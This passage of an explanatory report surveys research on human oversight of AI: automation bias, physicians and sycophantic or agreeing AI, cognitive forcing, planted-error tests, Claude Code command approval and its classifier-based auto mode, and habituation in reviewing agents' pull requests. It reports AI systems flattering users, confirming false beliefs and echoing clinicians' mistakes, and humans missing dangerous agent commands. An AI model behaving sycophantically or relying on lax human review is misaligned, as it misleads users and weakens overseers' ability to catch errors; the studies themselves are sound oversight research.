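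Some students blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's behavior. One thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student had not asked open questions. This explanation was partly true, but it kept the student from suspecting the chatbot. Each conversation lasted only about 15 minutes, and people might notice more over months of use. Sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, even though they were no better at noticing it.

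People who notice sycophancy react in different ways. Three of the students said they took an upbeat, agreeable tone in everyday chatbots as a sign of possible errors, and one of them would "rather have the chatbot be rude". Two others found a friendly tone encouraging. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, apparently because people found it insincere. Cheng's participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, so the effect on trust probably depends on the chatbot's manner and the setting.

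Tone is a poor guide to accuracy. In Naveed and Fain's benchmarks, the soft and hard versions each validated the user in 94.3% of responses, so a user could hardly have told them apart by how warmly they supported her. Yet under repeated pressure, the soft version was right about five times as often as the hard one.

To find better ways of recognising sycophancy, Noshin and colleagues studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users recognised it by stock phrases of praise. Others asked the same question with a different slant and saw the answer reverse, or compared the answer with a book or another chatbot. One user with a start-up deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all.

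The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the collection overrepresents people who had noticed it and does not measure how common such people are. Some users wanted affirmation, especially when isolated or dealing with trauma, and would not have seen it as a fault.

The start-up founder's method resembles planting errors to test an overseer, except that here the user tests the machine. A doctor could do the same with old scans whose diagnosis is certain, by giving the chatbot a wrong opinion and seeing whether it disagrees. Because the test requires cases where she already knows the answer, she can use it to learn how reliable the chatbot's agreement generally is, but not whether the chatbot is right about scan 412.

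### When an AI confirms an expert's first judgment

None of these experiments gave a sycophantic model to professionals doing their own work. The nearest evidence comes from AI systems that formed their answers independently and sometimes made the same mistake as the expert, which *AI and XAI second opinion* calls false confirmation. The paper describes a dispute about whether an AI can replace a second doctor. Kempt and Nagel would allow it unless the AI's conclusion differs significantly from the first doctor's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion either way. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, no second doctor would review a mistake that the first doctor and the AI share.

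Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, counted such cases among 109 physicians who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The physicians first diagnosed each lesion without AI. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed it again with suggestions and explanations from an AI.

| Physician's first diagnosis | AI's suggestion | Cases | Physician changed the diagnosis |
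|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right, so it disagreed | 359 | 199 (55%) |
| Wrong | Wrong, so it agreed | 150 | 19 (13%) |
| Right | Wrong, so it disagreed | 146 | 64 (44%) |
| Right | Right, so it agreed | 853 | 58 (7%) |

Physicians corrected more than half of their wrong first diagnoses when the AI disagreed with them and about an eighth when it agreed. But they also abandoned many correct diagnoses when it disagreed. Their ability to tell their wrong first diagnoses from their correct ones was about the same whether the AI agreed or not, with a d′ of about 0.3. Disagreement mostly made physicians more willing to change their minds, and this helped because the AI was right in 71% of the disagreements.

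These figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if the AI had been fully sycophantic and endorsed every first diagnosis. With the real AI, the physicians started with 509 wrong diagnoses and ended with 413. If they had changed their minds only as often as they did when the real AI agreed with them, they would have corrected about 64 wrong diagnoses and replaced about 68 right ones with wrong ones, so the AI's whole benefit would have disappeared.

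The estimate assumes that agreement caused the physicians to keep their diagnoses. But agreement was not assigned at random, and a mole that both a physician and an AI misdiagnose may be unusually hard to diagnose. Physicians would also have changed some of their diagnoses without any AI.

More accurate physicians shared fewer mistakes with the AI but were not clearly better at recognising them. The 15 most accurate physicians made the same mistake as the AI in 13 of 205 cases and kept it in 12 of those 13. The 20 least accurate made the same mistake in 41 of 272 cases and kept it in 37. *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, a bachelor's thesis by Rosenbacke (2026), reports the same pattern in 4,905 decisions by dermatologists, which may include the cases above.

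Disagreement can help even more when the AI is better. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, the AI contradicted a clinician's first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 cases. Clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and 96% of those switches were correct. An AI that repeated the clinician's first diagnosis would have prevented almost all of those corrections.

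Agreement may also make experts more confident in their mistakes. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, analysed the experiment in which 28 people working in pathology estimated percentages of tumor cells. When the AI's suggestion was close to the person's own first estimate and wrong in the same direction, average confidence in wrong final estimates was 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24 when the suggestion was further away. People also gave more weight to a nearby suggestion than to a distant one, though it is hard to tell which of two similar numbers somebody followed. Here too the agreement was accidental, and confidence may have been higher simply because images on which people and AI agree look easier.

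Some reassurance is reasonable when an AI agrees. In the melanoma study, 66% of first diagnoses were right, compared with 85% of those the AI agreed with. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* also described feeling reassured when an AI supported a treatment they had already planned. One said seeing other clinicians make the same choice gave "a little reassurance".

Agreement between a person and an AI deserves less weight when their opinions are not independent, and experts may overlook this. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists wrongly treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own information and also gave those predictions too little weight.

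### From students to professional overseers

Bo's students had little experience of the task and could not easily check what the chatbot told them, whereas a radiologist has years of practice and the scan in front of her. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians resisted wrong AI guidance better than lay people did. An expert can disagree with wrong guidance when it conflicts with her own judgment. But when a chatbot repeats her own mistake, she has to find a fault in a judgment she has just made, and the melanoma study suggests that experts are not very good at that.

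An AI that only labels scans cannot be sycophantic towards the doctor. Sycophancy becomes a risk when she can discuss a case with a chatbot before deciding, or when an AI agent reads her notes before writing its own assessment. Open questions like those in Bo's pilot sessions would then help only if the system could not already read her opinion elsewhere.

Most of these experiments were also short. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) included a three-week study, but it was about people's closest relationships. Over months, a professional might learn to discount a chatbot's agreement, or might stop asking colleagues who argue with her.

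In a fairly simple direct test, radiologists would give a first reading of scans with known diagnoses. They would then discuss each scan with one of two randomly assigned chatbots, one that adapted to their reading and one that answered without seeing it. The researchers would record how many wrong readings the radiologists corrected, how many correct readings they changed to wrong ones, how confident they were and which chatbot they preferred. Random assignment would remove the main doubt about the melanoma study, because deceptive cases would be equally common with both chatbots.

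## Trials of ways to improve error detection

A remedy for automation bias may help people tell wrong outputs from right ones, or it may only make them object more often.

Suppose the first hospital adds an on-screen warning that AI labels can be wrong, and the doctor starts overriding them more readily. Her hit rate rises from 60% to 80%, so she catches 40 of the 50 wrong labels instead of 30. But her d′ is still about 2.3, so her rate of mistaken overrides also rises, from 2% to about 7%, and she changes about 68 right labels instead of 19. The hospital ends up with 78 wrong labels, twice as many as before the warning and more than the 50 it would have if she never overrode the AI.

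Suppose researchers test the same warning on cases where half of the labels are wrong. The doctor judges 79% of the labels correctly without the warning and 86% with it, so the researchers report a success. The number of correct labels she overrode would reveal the problem, but many trials don't report this number.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is meant to get people to form their own view and compare it with the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known early test. It showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were right. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer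 before seeing them and then decide whether to revise.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions with a wrong suggestion | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions with a right suggestion (calculated from the other two rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Wrong suggestions lowered people's performance by 41 points with the ordinary designs, and forcing reduced that loss by 19 points. Forcing brought no clear gain overall, apparently because people also made less use of right suggestions. With forcing, they rejected 52% of the wrong suggestions, up from 36%, and about 33% of the right ones, up from 28%. This implies that d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 while the criterion fell, so forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, but also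 more inclined to reject suggestions in general. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had responded in the same way, forcing would have lowered their accuracy from about 69% to about 65%.

People also found the forcing designs more complex, and the designs helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, the share of fully correct answers when the suggestion was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

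Later results are less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, people who answered first did no better overall. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Cognitive forcing may also work differently when an AI produces a long piece of work instead of a label. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans each contained one planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a key step changed,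 some did both, and some did neither.

None of the three sets of questions reduced over-reliance significantly compared with no questions. The questions about assumptions did better than the "what if" questions, and the paper bases its favourable conclusion about them on that comparison. Even that advantage is doubtful, because people who considered assumptions gave the most accurate feedback only in the raw figures. After statistical adjustment for tasks and personal traits, their odds of being accurate were less than half those of people who had no questions. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected error-free work. Participants rated the combination of both sets as the most helpful, but it did not measurably improve their feedback.

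### Explanations, confidence scores and track records

An explanation is most useful when it makes an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. A doctor can check a suspected bleed in seconds if an arrow points to it. A "no bleed" label gives her no location to check, so she still has to search the whole of each image to find the 20 bleeds that the system missed.

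Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gained little from seeing which parts of an X-ray a biased model had used. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the effects of such cues are inconsistent across studies, although many have helped in particular settings.

Overseers may not look at explanations even when they are available. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments by the economist Alex Chan in which people acted as loan officers and allocated a real $10,000 loan between two borrowers. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations for them. People who earned more if loans were repaid avoided explanations more often, especially when they knew the explanations might mention race and gender. This difference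 almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants were probably avoiding uncomfortable information and not just extra reading.

In another experiment, Chan found that people undervalue explanations even when fairness is not at stake. An AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. The explanation was now more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would be unreliable, yet participants lowered their offers by 25.6%. Their offers rose only when Chan led them through this reasoning. An overseer with relevant knowledge of her own may therefore fail to ask for the explanation that would show her when to use that knowledge.

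Confidence scores take less effort to read, but they help only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 110 people received advice that was right 66% of the time. Only the quality of the confidence scores varied. People's final accuracy was 67% when the AI was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and 78% when it was almost always more confident in the right ones.

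People could have reached 66% by accepting every answer. To reach 78%, they had to reject wrong answers more often than right ones, so good confidence scores clearly helped them tell the two apart. But real systems' confidence scores are seldom that accurate, and overseers are most likely to miss an error when the system gives it a high score.

Showing people an AI's record on similar cases can help when the AI is confident but wrong. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when it was wrong but confident.

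An overseer can use an overall figure to judge how readily to object, but not which labels to object to. A doctor who knows that the AI has a poor record on scans of small children knows which labels to doubt. The local figure should therefore raise her sensitivity across the whole set of scans, although Gurney and colleagues do not report hits and mistaken overrides separately.

The participants made better decisions without feeling that they understood the system better, so a hospital could not evaluate this remedy by asking its doctors. The hospital would also need past cases with confirmed diagnoses and a sound way to decide which ones are similar. An unusual patient may have too few similar cases to give a useful figure.

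### A traffic light for doubtful answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a nudge against automation bias. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. The team, which also ran the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without the nudge. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

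The nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. It also gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The light differs from case to case, so it could have helped physicians identify which recommendations were wrong. But half of the recommendations were wrong, as in the example of the warning on the hospital's screen, and with that many errors, greater suspicion alone can produce a gain of this size. Without separate scores for right and wrong recommendations, we can't tell how much the nudge helped physicians identify errors and how much it just made them more suspicious. It is also unclear which part of the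 nudge worked, though the study of 272 people suggests that the general accuracy figure did little.

Physicians may simply have deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT. That would be an improvement if three other models can catch most of ChatGPT's errors. It would be harmful when all four models make the same mistake, because a green light would reassure a physician who might otherwise have had doubts. A hospital would also have to pay for three more models and measure how often the light is wrong.

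### Practice and planted errors

Overseers could learn what a system's mistakes look like by practicing on its known failures. A doctor who has studied 50 bleeds that her hospital's system missed might learn that it overlooks small ones near the skull. More general instruction did not fully protect Skitka's students or the physicians in Qazi's earlier trial from automation bias.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and look for points it had awarded unjustly, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure whether these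 approaches caught more errors.

Airport screeners practise during their normal work on fictional threats that software inserts into their X-ray images. This gives them feedback that real bags rarely provide, since nobody learns about a weapon that passed through unnoticed. It also makes threats more common. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, largely because they become more willing to decide that nothing is there.

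Making targets more common mostly reverses this shift in the criterion, so false alarms are likely to rise. An airport can accept more false alarms because each one takes a few minutes of searching to resolve. A hospital could plant errors mainly among the "no bleed" labels, so that the doctor does not become more willing to change correct "bleed" labels.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how well a doctor detects errors. If she catches 12 of 20, the true share she catches could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The hospital must remove every planted error before it affects a patient. The errors must also resemble the system's real ones, or the doctor may only learn to recognise the fakes.

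Practice helps little when overseers are too tired to apply it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that organisations rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their professional skills, and that developers build pauses into AI agents at important points. These proposals are reasonable and draw on older research on automation, but the paper does not test them.

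### Assistants that argue both sides or give no answer

An AI could also present the case against its own answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single copy.

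A single adviser that is wrong half of the time is a weak baseline for debate. According to the published counts, people reached the right answer in about 84% of the sessions where the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. If they had responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have done better with it than with debate. Debate may still be the safer choice when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is.

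Recchia, Mangat and colleagues used a more realistic comparison in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments made them more accurate where GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The benefit must have been too small to matter overall, or losses on questions where GPT-4 was right must have offset it.

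In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Another kind of assistant gives no answer and only prompts the user to think. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better one was available free. Their payment was non-refundable, but participants who had paid $300 or £300 were more likely to keep the original room than those who had paid a tenth of that. The difference was 29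 percentage points without AI and 16 with an assistant that gave direct advice. An assistant that only encouraged reflection did not significantly reduce the difference.

Direct advice was not always better. In a choice between magazine subscriptions, the direct assistant reasoned incoherently and made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes another look attractive. An assistant that prompts reflection without giving answers cannot pass on a wrong one, but it takes patience to use. Only 65% of the people assigned to it finished the experiment attentively, compared with 70% for the direct assistant and 94% without AI, so the people remaining in each group may not be comparable. BIT planted no errors in the advice, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether prompting reflection would help an overseer catch them.

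### Independent answers and a tie-breaker

A hospital can have a doctor and an AI each read a scan without seeing the other's answer, so that the doctor doesn't have to judge the AI's advice. If they agree, the hospital accepts the answer, and if they disagree, a second doctor who has seen neither answer decides. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, to estimate how well this method would work. They combined answers that people had given without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice.

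The independent method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. Most of the difference came from cases where the AI contradicted the first person.

| When the AI and the first person disagreed | Person who received the AI's advice | Independent tie-breaker |
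|---|---|---|
| AI was right: final answer agreed with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice rejected 80% of the AI's wrong answers and 66% of its right ones, while the tie-breakers rejected 47% and 29%. The two groups were almost equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 0.4 and 0.5, respectively). The tie-breakers did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right in these disagreements.

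This makes the method a good way to improve accuracy but a doubtful safeguard against a failing AI. When the first doctor makes the same mistake as the AI, no second person checks the case. The method also needs a competent second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In a test on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, people who received AI advice with explanations sometimes did better.

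### When asking first gives the model something to agree with

Asking for the doctor's view first protects her from the AI's influence, but her view may then influence the AI's advice. The early forcing experiments could not detect this problem because they used fixed advice. Researchers have since tested parts of this problem.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a system based on GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote down its own answers and then pasted them into the system with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of the cases where the physician went first and 3% of the cases where the AI went first.

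Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups did better than physicians using only ordinary references, who scored 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that answered first scored 8.9 points lower than the group that saw the AI's output first. Physicians may have held on to their first answers, or the AI's output may have added less once the AI had those answers. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

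In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a clinician's notes affect the AI's own diagnoses. They gave 61 published cases to 21 configurations of eight models, with and without the notes. Notes that omitted the correct diagnosis lowered the rate at which the models listed it by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but barely changed for some versions of Gemini 3 Pro. Notes from an expert raised the rate by 20.4 points, partly because the models could copy the correct diagnosis from them.

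In tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, telling the models that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones. A doctor could add such a sentence herself, but she is least likely to think of it when she is confident and wrong.

People may also correct for some sycophancy themselves. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that advice from sycophantic models still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. On average, the participants seemed to discount the advice for sycophancy while learning from it. That is reassuring about polarisation, but the doctor could not use an average discount to tell whether the chatbot's agreement about scan 412 was genuine.

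A simple way to keep the doctor's and the model's answers independent is to store the doctor's first reading where the model cannot see it. Neither Everett's trial nor Lopez's simulations compared hiding doctors' readings from the model with letting it see them, so nobody knows how many more errors hiding them would help doctors catch. Hiding the reading permanently would also withhold useful observations from the model. The hospital could instead ask the model for an answer both before and after it sees the doctor's reading, and show her both answers. If the model changed its answer to match hers when she had added only an opinion, she would know not to count its agreement as a second reading.

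## Records from deployed systems

If the doctor at the first hospital used to change 5% of the AI's labels and now changes 2%, the AI may have improved or she may have stopped looking closely. To find out, the hospital has to check which of her changes were right and which wrong labels she left unchanged.

Ordinary records seldom contain this information. But occasionally engineers discover that a system has been giving wrong answers for months, and researchers can examine what its users did during that time.

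### Call screeners with a faulty risk score

This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people can call a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that showed workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the people involved. If a child's risk of having to leave home scored 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

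A technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool showed some scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores that a working tool would have shown. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. If they had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated families with the same score equally often.

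The investigators' findings support the workers' judgment. Of the families they visited, the investigators accepted for services more than half of those with understated scores in this range and 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at noticing when a score was too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with overstated scores about as often as families with correct ones. When the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval to close a case, workers still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases with that requirement. Such investigations can burden families that did nothing wrong.

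A worker who ignored the score and decided from the call alone would have produced much the same pattern, so some of this success may not have come from checking the score. But workers did give the tool some weight. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the families that a working tool would have put in the top category, up from 58% before. Also, "too low" here means lower than the intended score, which is itself only a prediction, and most of the errors were small.

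The workers had unusually good conditions for catching errors. They heard the call, which the tool did not use. They could also open the county's records, which still held the correct information when the tool received a zero. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after its introduction will do as well. Bainbridge raised the same question about the successors of manual operators.

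The workers compensated for many wrong scores, apparently without realising that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

In many American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence if released before trial, and the judge may depart from its recommendation. These overrides are hard to check because, when a judge detains someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out what that person would have done.

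Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem by comparing judges who handle similar cases. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

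A court that looked only at the average would conclude that no judge should keep the power to override. It could do better by leaving that power with the judges who use it well, but it would first have to evaluate each judge's overrides, and it would have little data on judges who rarely override.

The judges' task was harder in one respect than that of the hotline workers, who could correct a score using records that showed the tool's inputs were wrong. A judge who disagrees with a risk score usually has no such record, only a different prediction about how a stranger will behave. Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

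### Approving what an AI agent does

Claude Code originally asked users to approve its commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The company suspects that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't confirm this, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

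Anthropic therefore also planted errors. While 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks, it replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

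| Dangerous commands | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

As a second check behind the classifier, the testers in this experiment would have caught only six of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it caught. The rate may have been lower for the missed commands because some commands that get past the classifier also look harmless to people.

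Testers also became less careful as they worked, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers had no project of their own at risk, and a developer who did might read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting auto mode. Anthropic's announcement omits how many harmless commands the testers rejected or the classifier blocked. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests, their d′ was about 0.8, which would mean they had some ability to recognise danger but objected very rarely.

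Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in their skill or their tasks.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may review these changes more carefully if they no longer see many trivial requests first, but the experiment did not test that.

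Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual commands. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, concludes that people are good at judging an agent's overall direction. The rejection rate cannot show this, because a user may reject a plan that contains a mistake, but she may also have changed her mind or described the task badly. Inferring carelessness from an approval rate has the same problem. The farm cooperative trial also gives reason to doubt the conclusion, since its analysts mostly accepted the agent's view on questions of method.

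### What experience changes

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom, but they also interrupt it more. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

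Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each action in advance and experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experience simply makes people passive. But users also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that doesn't stop for approval. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. The data do not show how many harmful actions went through without interruption.

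People also supervise agents less as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step of a long task may be impractical. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for this by asking questions, and on complex tasks it paused to ask more often than people interrupted it. An overseer can use these questions to decide where to look, but the agent will not ask when it is confident in a wrong answer.

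Software developers also review agents' finished work. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a proposed change is called a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents over about seven months.

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
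|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median wait before the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, down from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. They had not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose.

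Yu and colleagues think that reviewers with growing workloads had become used to approving agents' code and were inspecting it less. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept commenting as much as before. This argument is weak, because the number of comments depends on how many faults a reviewer finds as well as on how hard she looks. The agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Counting the bugs that later turned up in approved code would help settle the question.

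### Conversations that people rate highly

People who use a chatbot at home have no assigned duty to oversee it, but they can disregard anything it tells them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to false beliefs, to moral judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values.

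Claude models sorted the conversations to protect users' privacy. One model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, the second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The other two kinds were rarer. Such low rates are sensitive to small classification errors. If the model wrongly flagged just one conversation in 2,000, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health, but under 1% on software.

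The false beliefs usually began as users' own suspicions, for example that relatives and officials were spying on them, which Claude then emphatically confirmed. Users built on the confirmation and asked for more, and they rarely tested the belief against other evidence. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, there were signs that the user had done something inconsistent with their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and immediately regretting it. The true figures are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to the chatbot to say so.

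The same researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, an error they could not mark down without noticing it. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their values, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the main signs for identifying these cases.

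Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could come from changes in the models, in who leaves ratings, or in what those people are willing to discuss with a chatbot. The study cannot separate these causes. It also cannot show that a different answer would have earned a lower rating from the same user.

If a company trained its models directly on such ratings, it would reward answers that users should have questioned. To test this in a more realistic setup, the researchers took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so the reward model was better than raw user ratings but did not correct the problem.

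### Loss of skill

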